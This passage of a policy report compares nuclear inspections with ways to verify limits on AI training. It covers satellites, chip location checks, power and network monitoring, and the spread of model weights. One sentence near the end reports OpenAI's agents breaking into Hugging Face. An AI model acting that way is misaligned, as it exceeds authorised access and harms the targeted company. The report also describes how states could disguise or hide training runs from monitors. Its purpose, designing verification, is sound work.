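Once observers know where a site is, they can check claims about it. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from 18 days earlier that shows unfinished foundations. The steel was nearing completion only in August. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 gas turbines when xAI's permits covered 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. Outsiders found that breach by counting turbines, much as inspectors counted missiles under arms control treaties.

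### How much power each technology needs

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much sorting of atoms a plant has done. By the standard formula, each kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium takes about 193 SWU, if the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. The IAEA's quantity for one bomb, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, therefore takes a little over 5,000 SWU. The enrichment industry's usual figure for modern centrifuges is about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so a plant that makes one bomb's uranium in a year draws on average

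5,000 × 50 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 29 kW

Gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and uses about 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges. The plants were also enormous. The one the Manhattan Project built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was a U-shaped building with arms half a mile long. A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so making 8 kilograms a year requires about 22 MW of heat.

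*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. The example cluster would therefore draw about 190 MW, not counting networking and cooling.

| Activity | Average power |
|---|---|
| Centrifuges making one bomb's uranium a year | 0.03 MW of electricity |
| Gaseous diffusion making the same amount | 1.4 MW of electricity |
| A reactor making one bomb's plutonium a year | 22 MW of heat |
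| 145,000 H100s training a model | 190 MW of electricity |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a rule of thumb that 1 GW supplies about a million American homes. By that measure, the centrifuges use as much electricity as 30 homes, and the chips use as much as 190,000 homes. Cruder centrifuges would use more, but a plant using even ten times as much would not stand out from an ordinary factory.

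This comparison favours AI inspectors now, but their advantage will shrink for a training run of fixed size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the amount of computation chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At the efficiency of the Abilene site, 145,000 H100-equivalents draw about 120 MW. If the trend continues, the same computing power will need less than 10 MW in a little over five years. A leading run, however, would become more visible. If it needed 16 times the compute two years from now, it would draw about six times the power, even with more efficient chips.

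### Hidden nuclear plants

Even large nuclear plants have gone unnoticed for years. Iraq's programme came to light only after the 1991 war, and three other well-known cases date from the 2000s.

Iran dug large underground halls for centrifuges at Natanz. Independent analysts found the site on commercial satellite images only after an Iranian opposition group disclosed it in 2002. Fordow, a smaller plant with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, lies inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009, after their intelligence agencies had followed the project for some time. Both plants became public after years of construction but before they were enriching uranium on a large scale.

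Syria hid a nuclear reactor, though reactors should be relatively easy to find. It put the reactor in a plain square building near the Euphrates and cooled it with river water, so the site needed no cooling tower. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but could not tell what it was until they obtained photographs from inside. Israel bombed it in September 2007.

Satellites can show that a building exists but may not show what it is for. In these cases, human sources or secret intelligence usually had to reveal the purpose. A 190 MW data centre gives off more heat than the Syrian reactor did and is much harder to pass off as a small workshop, but a state has more innocent reasons to own a data centre than a reactor.

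Nuclear inspectors can also test a building for traces of past work with uranium. Plants that process uranium release microscopic particles, which settle on walls, floors and equipment. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the proportions of uranium isotopes in single particles. This can show how far a plant enriched its uranium, even years later. In 2003 inspectors used this technique to find highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had declared none. Iran said the particles came from imported second-hand equipment, and the IAEA later found this plausible for most of them. In Syria, inspectors found uranium particles in 2008, after the government had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site.

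Unlike nuclear work, AI training leaves no lasting physical trace in the building. After a forbidden run, the owner can return the chips to serving customers. Inspectors who arrive a year later would have to rely on records, witnesses or the model itself, and the owner can delete or move most of these.

### Estimates for an undeclared data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A cluster of that size fits in about 2,000 square metres, but it stands out because it needs cooling towers usually found on much bigger buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

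The 10 MW limit rests mainly on one test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. This suggests that the example cluster could be recognised in an image, but searching a whole country is harder than classifying pictures of known sites. If a country has 500,000 large buildings and the program wrongly flags one in 500, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings to find one hidden site. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are suited to finding data centres from scratch at all, because the buildings can look so generic.

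Other evidence can shorten the list of possible sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even free images show the power lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much electricity as large data centres. It predicts that inspectors could easily visit any site with unusually high consumption, although this assumes the host government lets them in. Cryptocurrency mines complicate the search because they also run day and night. The United States alone has 137 known mines, some as large as 500 MW. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using suppliers' records, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips.

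Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger one to be difficult to conceal. To help hide a cluster, a government could, for example, generate its own electricity rather than draw on the public grid. They also use sales data to set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten believe most of the others are traceable too, which leaves about a million missing. That would be enough for almost seven example runs, although one cheat is unlikely to hold all the missing chips.

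The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has estimated how much compute China could hide under an AI agreement with the United States. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both the diversion and the American countermeasures are competent. According to a comment under *Additional Research for Plan A*, the group is 80 per cent confident that China would get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. The share is small because the group expects world compute to grow enormously by the time of the deal, but that much compute would still support ten of the example runs.

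These figures come from judgement and modelling, because there has not yet been an AI agreement for anyone to break. The AI Futures team says its members disagreed about covert projects. The assumption about timing is still useful, because if a cheat can stockpile chips during negotiations, governments should begin registering chips before they have a treaty.

The nuclear estimates are no more reliable. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) infers from the IAEA's target of a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion that inspectors would miss only about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment. But that target applies to declared plants, and inspectors have a much worse record of finding hidden ones.

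A search also has to succeed in time. The Federation of American Scientists says a data centre normally takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build, while the example run takes just over three months. Observers therefore have their best chance during construction, when they can see cleared land, new power lines and equipment outside the building. A cheat who converted an existing factory would give them much less warning. Governments may be able to detect more than public researchers think, but the Institute for Progress recommends that even US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute.

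### Splitting a training run among many sites

A developer could avoid building one conspicuous site by dividing the chips among many sites. Chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections, but newer methods let distant groups of chips exchange results less often. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. It reported that the chips spent 83 per cent of their time computing, compared with 96 per cent when all of them were in the United States. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than the example. Other developers have since attempted larger runs, but the efficiency of 112 chips is weak evidence of how efficient 145,000 would be.

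If the loss stayed the same at that scale, a cheat would need about 175,000 H100s instead of 145,000. These would fill 18 sites at the 10 MW limit, or 175 sites with 1,000 chips each. The smaller sites would be hard to spot individually, but each one needs staff, equipment and a network connection, and finding any one could expose the others.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, makes this argument in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. Under the strict agreement it proposes, hiding from inspectors would take tens of thousands of small installations, and technicians would have to visit every one. MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician would report the operation. The argument also relies on governments having located most chips when the agreement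 began, leaving few to hide. It is convincing for a network of tens of thousands of sites. Much more would depend on the chip count if a disciplined security service ran 18 sites, and the Megaspeed case shows how many chips can go missing from one company's inventory.

### What satellites cannot show

The simplest way to hide a forbidden run is to do it in a known data centre. Any of the sites in the table has enough chips, and the run would occupy only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Most of these have ordinary uses.

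Satellite photographs of a data centre show when construction began, how much cooling the owner installed and sometimes, before the roof goes on, how many rows of equipment the building will hold. They cannot show which chips are inside. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans. The power supply may also be at a different site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi.

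Thermal images from space could show whether a data centre is running. In December 2025 SatVu, which sells such images, published one that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mine in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). Similar images could help to enforce a complete shutdown by revealing activity at a supposedly idle site. They would be much less useful for enforcing a limit on training, because chips also get hot when they serve customers.

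Outsiders often don't know whose work a data centre is doing, because rental deals between AI companies and owners such as Oracle and Amazon are often secret, according to Epoch AI. A frontier training site is probably easier to find than a small centrifuge plant, at least for the next few years. But an undeclared centrifuge plant is suspicious as soon as someone identifies it, whereas an AI data centre could be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips, the network or the owner's records to find out which.

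## Tests of methods for checking what AI chips compute

An IAEA inspector can weigh a container of uranium and measure its enrichment to work out how close the material is to a bomb. Examining an AI chip doesn't reveal what it computed, so inspectors need another way to find out, while the operator will want to keep its models, methods and customers' data secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, sets out a detailed plan. Its lead author is Mauricio Baker, who also wrote the 2023 study of nuclear inspections. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that those data centres did no undeclared work, and that no data centres are hidden. Every check except the search for hidden data centres requires access to the chips, the cables around them or the people who run them.

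### Where is the chip?

The simplest proposal is a register of every advanced chip, its owner and its location. Inspectors could check the register in person, as Nvidia did when it inventoried Megaspeed's equipment, but owners can move chips between visits. A quicker way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A chip smuggled to Shanghai would take at least 37 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, which is more than 3,700 kilometres away.

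*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests a check of this kind on rented GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. One of the 169 measuring points that responded reported a physically impossible time because its registered location was wrong. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), manufacturers could add automatic checks by updating the chips' firmware (built-in software). The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

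*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that network timing alone is not enough to verify a chip's location. The method also depends on nobody extracting the chip's key. Location checks would make smuggling much harder, but a chip in an approved location could still do forbidden work.

### Logs and random samples

Much of the later work on checking the computation itself builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under its scheme, each chip's firmware occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a transcript. They then re-run parts of the training, under conditions that both sides trust,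 to confirm that the transcript leads to those weights. The inspectors handle hashes, short codes computed from a file, so they can detect a changed file without reading it.

Random sampling makes this surprisingly cheap. Suppose a country has 2 million registered H100s and secretly uses 145,000 of them, or 7.25 per cent, for the example run. The chance that n randomly chosen chips all miss the run is

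(1 − 0.0725)ⁿ

With 40 chips, that is about 5 per cent. If the cheat used 40,000 chips for a year instead, inspectors would need about 150 chips for the same confidence. The IAEA samples containers of nuclear material on the same principle. But the calculation assumes that every chip is in the register and that nobody has altered the logs.

Today's chips do not justify the second assumption. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the chip's counters. The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran and keep the data secret even from the machine's owner. Researchers have repeatedly broken such environments, and Nvidia says its version is not meant to withstand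 advanced physical attacks. A state that owns the chips could take them apart in a laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the technology needs more research before a treaty could rely on it.

Monfared and colleagues try to check GPU use without trusted hardware. They send a GPU timed puzzles that occupy its processors or memory, and a slow answer suggests that the GPU is busy with something else. They present the results as indications of use, not proof, and the puzzles also consume power.

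Who makes the secure chip also matters. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that it had any. China would be just as suspicious of a logging feature designed in California, and American inspectors would be equally wary of one designed by Huawei.

### Can inspectors repeat the calculation?

Re-running declared work doesn't always give the same result, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model was given the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs. If honest operators can't repeat their own results, a dishonest one can blame any mismatch on rounding.

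Karvonen and colleagues check a model's output by re-running the model with the same random seed, the number that determines its "random" choices. More than 98 per cent of the tokens, or pieces of text, then match the original exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detects when an operator has substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. The method costs the operator nothing. Subtle changes are harder to detect when operators use several types of chip.

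That tolerance for small mismatches still leaves some room to hide information. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, eliminated the mismatches for most of the models he tested. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. For the rest, he found that an inspector can reproduce the results down to the last bit by knowing the chip type, the software, the number format, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to record just one extra number per step. An earlier method of getting repeatable results slowed the chips by about 20 per cent. Cankaya also reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia GPU on ordinary processors, so inspectors may not need the same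 chips.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that inspectors will still need to allow some tolerance, because real operators use a mix of hardware and software. They were thinking mainly of customers checking a supplier. A treaty could require operators to keep the records that Cankaya's method needs, so exact checking is more realistic for states than for customers.

Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the re-run by letting an operator prove mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. They are far too slow at present. By the figures Karvonen and colleagues cite, proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes weaknesses in the alternatives too. Trusted execution environments are fast, but inspectors have to trust the manufacturer. Replaying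 saved stages of training takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance.

Tests of methods for checking training have been small. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs, and report little extra work for the developer on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. *OVIG* (2026) warns that exact replay is hard in training systems tuned for speed, so it compares the adjustments made to the weights and allows for small numerical differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also allows for small differences, and divides the training record into blocks that separate machines can check at the same time. *ReplayAudit* (2026) compares such schemes and finds that each relies on something different, such as a secure enclave or honest records of training.

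These methods can catch a false declaration. They can't catch work that the operator never declared.

### Telling training from other work by its power use

In each training step, which takes about a second, the chips compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. The software then updates the weights, which changes the power draw in a distinct way and never happens when chips are answering questions.

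*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program trained to recognise hidden ML training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting these readings does not slow the chips or expose model weights or data. But the operator could forge the readings, because their own computer reports them, so the test assumes that a future security feature would prevent this.

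Measurements from an inspector's own sensor don't depend on that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took recordings while it ran 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of chip and probe, but his program learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so inspectors don't have to anticipate each disguise.

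Inspectors would find it easier to put one power meter on a building than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using such a meter to detect AI training. Their program follows the rhythm of training in the power readings as that rhythm speeds up and slows down. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

| Test | Evidence | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise tried |
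|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU types, with up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one chip | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within about 3 seconds | At least 99.9% of recorded intervals flagged |
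| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation only | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | At least 87% of runs caught over a day |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In small training experiments, the disguise that worked best in the data-centre simulation required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If that held for the example run, a cheat would need between 280,000 and 530,000 H100s instead of 145,000. A cluster that size is harder to buy and to hide, so a sensor may be worth installing even if a cheat can fool it.

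False alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work by a single chip. At that rate, 145,000 chips would produce more than 16,000 alarms an hour. A real training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could look for alarms that coincide, but nobody in these studies tested that on a large cluster. The building meter avoids the problem by taking one combined reading for the building. However, it detects a regular rhythm, so other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set it off.

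Kimpson's method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the monitor may later classify training as normal, with no sign that it is failing. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some known training, but this does not expose every kind of corruption. Kimpson did not test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to evade the monitor, as a government with much to gain would do.

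### How much work can a power meter miss?

To enforce an agreement with a compute ceiling, inspectors need to know both how much a chip calculated and what kind of work it did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which an operator proves what each declared job was and shows that the jobs add up to everything the chips could have done, leaving no time for a forbidden run.

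Power use might reveal whether the total is right, because every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how far an operator could cheat such a check. The most hidden work that a meter can't rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity for declared work, is the smaller of

h(a − b)/c + s  and  g(1 − h)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation might take at most a and at least b units of energy, and a hidden one might take as little as c. Uncertainty about fans, idle power and other overheads is s, and g is how much faster the chip runs in the number format used for hidden work. The first expression is the energy the cheat can explain away, and the second is the time left on the chip. If declared work takes half the capacity and hidden work runs twice as fast, the remaining time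 alone has room for a full chip's worth of hidden operations.

With measurements from Nvidia's A100, the worst-case limit on hidden computation is 1.16, so a power meter alone rules out very little. Kimpson and colleagues also found a way to run the chip that hides at least 0.41. The limit falls to 0.059 if inspectors can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions.

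Even 5.9 per cent of a large site's capacity is a lot of computing power. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. If the A100 figure applied there, 5.9 per cent of its peak capacity would be 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough to complete the example run in about 90 days. This is a pessimistic limit, and a cheat would have to spread the training thinly over every chip without disturbing the declared work. Still, inspectors at the largest sites would need evidence besides electricity use.

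### Cables and people

That evidence could come from network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors would keep only the hashes. They could later choose records at random, and the operator, who would keep the data, would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The gateway would not stop a forbidden run, but it would make it hard to get the finished model out of the building unnoticed. Nobody has built it, and it would work only if guards ensured that no other cable or storage device left the site.

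Inspectors could also limit the links between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers small groups of chips with only slow links between the groups. Sending one full update of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights over a link of one gigabit per second would take almost four and a half hours, while ordinary training exchanges results about once a second. Text answers to customers are small enough to send easily. Inspectors could see the limit in the cabling without learning any secrets. The limit would work less well against newer training methods that exchange results less often, such as the one Prime Intellect used across three continents. It would also hamper inference with models too large for one group of chips.

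Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need no new technology, and human sources helped to expose the secret Soviet and Iranian programmes. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 1 in 200 chance of revealing it within a year. The chance that it stays secret for the year is then 8 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if 50 people know. The assumption of independence is unsafe, because a government could choose loyal staff and threaten them. Human sources are more useful in countries where people can safely talk to foreigners, and less useful if AI systems take over work that would otherwise need more staff.

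### How the layers fit together, and how soon

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups these methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each covers weaknesses in the others. Sensors still work if someone has tampered with the chip, re-running the work catches false declarations that look normal on a meter, and a whistleblower may know about a building missing from every register. RAND's researchers think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself.

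RAND's researchers may overestimate how independent the layers are. Network taps and sensors both need a secure computing facility where inspectors can check the operator's data, and a flaw there would weaken both. The three layers that depend on people could all fail together in a disciplined country. The researchers acknowledge that it will probably be possible to evade the chip, network and sensor layers until much more research is done, and that some layers need hardware no one has made.

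Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fastest. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, though equipping every large data centre would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a way to monitor weight changes in a chip's memory will exist within three years. New security features would take longest, because manufacturers must design them and then sell enough chips that have them. If the computing power sold keeps doubling every nine months and every new chip has the features, older chips would provide a quarter of the world's computing power after 18 months and about 6 per cent after three years. But inspectors could not ignore the older chips, because those that existed in January 2026 could run the example a hundred times at once.

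In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine five families of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They find workable ways to verify AI agreements and argue that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons, which face severe political obstacles.

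Sceptics who call AI unverifiable have a weaker case than they did in 2023, when Shavit's scheme was a list of unsolved problems. Researchers have since recognised training from measurements taken outside a chip and reproduced inference exactly on real hardware. But the experiments used only a few chips, while a working data centre has tens of thousands. The researchers themselves also devised the attempts to disguise workloads, and a state could employ professional hackers to defeat the sensors. Rahman and Cankaya have a stake in the result because they work at MIRI, whose proposed halt to superintelligence depends on verification. Rahman and Tajdari have published their code, and Gargiulo and Kulp their recordings, so others can check these two studies.

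### How nuclear inspectors protected secrets

During New START inspections, the inspected country could keep its warheads covered because inspectors only needed to count them. If the country said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. A limit on the number of chips at a site would be equally easy to check without exposing secrets, but it would also restrict permitted work.

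Checking that a warhead is real before dismantling it is hard because a detailed measurement would reveal its design. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on instruments that would measure the plutonium inside a container but show only a red or green light. The host had to be sure that the instrument leaked nothing else, and the inspector had to be sure that it didn't show green regardless of what was inside. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues deals with a similar problem by splitting the light in optical fibres, so that the operator can read everything that goes to the inspectors. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other could have altered.

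In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a warhead check in *Nature* based on ideas from zero-knowledge proofs. The host secretly preloads sets of detectors with the negative of the image that neutrons would make after passing through a genuine warhead. The inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind a reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead being tested. If the warheads match, the neutrons fill in the negative and every detector shows the same count, which reveals nothing about the design. If the tested warhead is fake, the counts differ. The host can't preload a negative that matches the fake without risking that the inspector puts it behind the reference warhead. A team including Glaser and Goldston tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty has used it.

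The warhead check requires a reference warhead that both sides believe is genuine, just as Kimpson's requires an honest recording of permitted work. This requirement is easier to meet for warheads, because their designs stay the same for decades. AI companies change their models and software every few weeks, so inspectors would have to keep renewing their reference recordings, and each renewal would be a new opportunity to cheat.

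### Work that is still hard to check

Most of these methods rely on telling training apart from inference, which reinforcement learning makes harder. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are ordinary inference, and chips that only run attempts never update the weights. If attempts took up four-fifths of the computation and a treaty counted only the updates, a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

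A treaty could count the attempts as training, but inspectors would then have to know what happened to the outputs. Re-running can confirm that a model wrote a piece of text, but not whether a customer read it or another computer used it for training. Records of traffic inside the data centre could show where the text went, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists analysing them as an unsolved problem. Power sensors are therefore best suited to a rule against conventional large training runs, which may become a smaller part of how companies improve their models.

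Research on better algorithms is even harder to monitor. A team can test a new method with a few chips and describe it in a short document. Shavit's scheme leaves out small-scale training because checking it would mean policing personal computers. Unlike a bomb design without fissile material, a better training method is useful even under a compute ceiling, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling to hold capabilities steady.

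Inspectors could find military clusters but might not be allowed in. Armed forces may refuse to hand over even hashed records, because they would have to produce the underlying data if an inspector challenged a record. An agreement could exempt small military sites. A site with fewer than 40,000 H100s could not finish the example run within a year, so inspectors might only have to count its chips or limit its power supply. They would also have to restrict connections between exempt sites to stop an army from combining several of them. Larger military clusters, which a rival would fear most, would need the same checks as commercial ones. If a government refused those checks, its rival would have to rely on its promise about how the clusters were used.

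## How fast models and methods are copied

Inspectors who monitor chips can catch a developer during training, but they can do little about a model that someone has already copied. Afina and Lewis (2023) make this one of their main objections to an IAEA for AI in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the British research institute Chatham House. They argue that controls on special materials can keep countries from building nuclear weapons, but that AI is software with uses everywhere and is difficult or impossible to contain, especially as developers release more models openly.

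The objection is stronger now than in 2023 because downloadable models are much better. Once a dangerous model's weights get out, no government can recall them or count the copies, and anyone with a copy can rent the chips to run it. But weights and methods spread through theft, open release, distillation and independent rediscovery, and governments have more control over some of these than others.

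### Theft

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If the owner limited all traffic leaving the building to 10 megabits per second, copying the model over the network would take more than 18 days, and the connection could still carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second to customers. Such a limit gives guards time to notice a theft over the network, but it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive.

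The best-known leaks came from people with permission to use the model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. That same year, RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that companies could not yet protect them from the most capable states.

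There is little public evidence that any state has stolen a frontier model. This is only slightly reassuring, because the owner of a stolen file still has it and may never notice the theft. States have less reason to steal a model if they expect to download a similar one a few months later, so theft matters most for models that companies keep to themselves.

### Open release

Much of the spread happens without theft, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of some of their best models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one between January and late May 2026.

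Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind the leading model using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, which only have to beat the older leader in 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. An earlier analysis found a lag of three months for 2023 to late 2025, so open models have stayed close to the leaders for over three years.

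Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses 70 short tasks and several "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. One range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, and on the ranges it matched closed models that were seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

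| Test | Best open model's lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general estimate of the lag is probably too low. Companies sometimes keep their best models private, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would put the lag nearer eight months. But private testers often use Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may reduce the models' performance.

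An average lag is also a poor guide to how quickly open models will match a sudden jump. AISI warns that its result does not show whether they will soon match the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has not matched the leaders on the hardest hacking work. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave it 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser to exploit. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. CAISI had previously found GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models.

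People also use these models heavily. Yang (2026) reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic on OpenRouter in February 2026 to a majority in September. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. In what it calls the Global South, Chinese models' share was about two-thirds. These figures leave out the many people who go directly to a company such as OpenAI, and some Chinese models are closed.

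Yang uses the figures to argue that the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis is a poor model for AI. Nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, stay in known places and have a chain of command, while most AI risk has none of these features. He would prefer an early-warning system like those health authorities use for new diseases. That makes sense for models already in circulation, since governments can detect and respond to their effects but can't confiscate every copy.

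The comparison with a pathogen works less well before a model is released. A virus spreads without anyone's permission, but only a few companies can train a leading open model, and each one decides whether to publish it. Governments could therefore require tests before release. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

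A ban on open release would also have drawbacks. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Companies behind the leaders also use openness to win users, so they would want something in return for giving it up.

### Distillation

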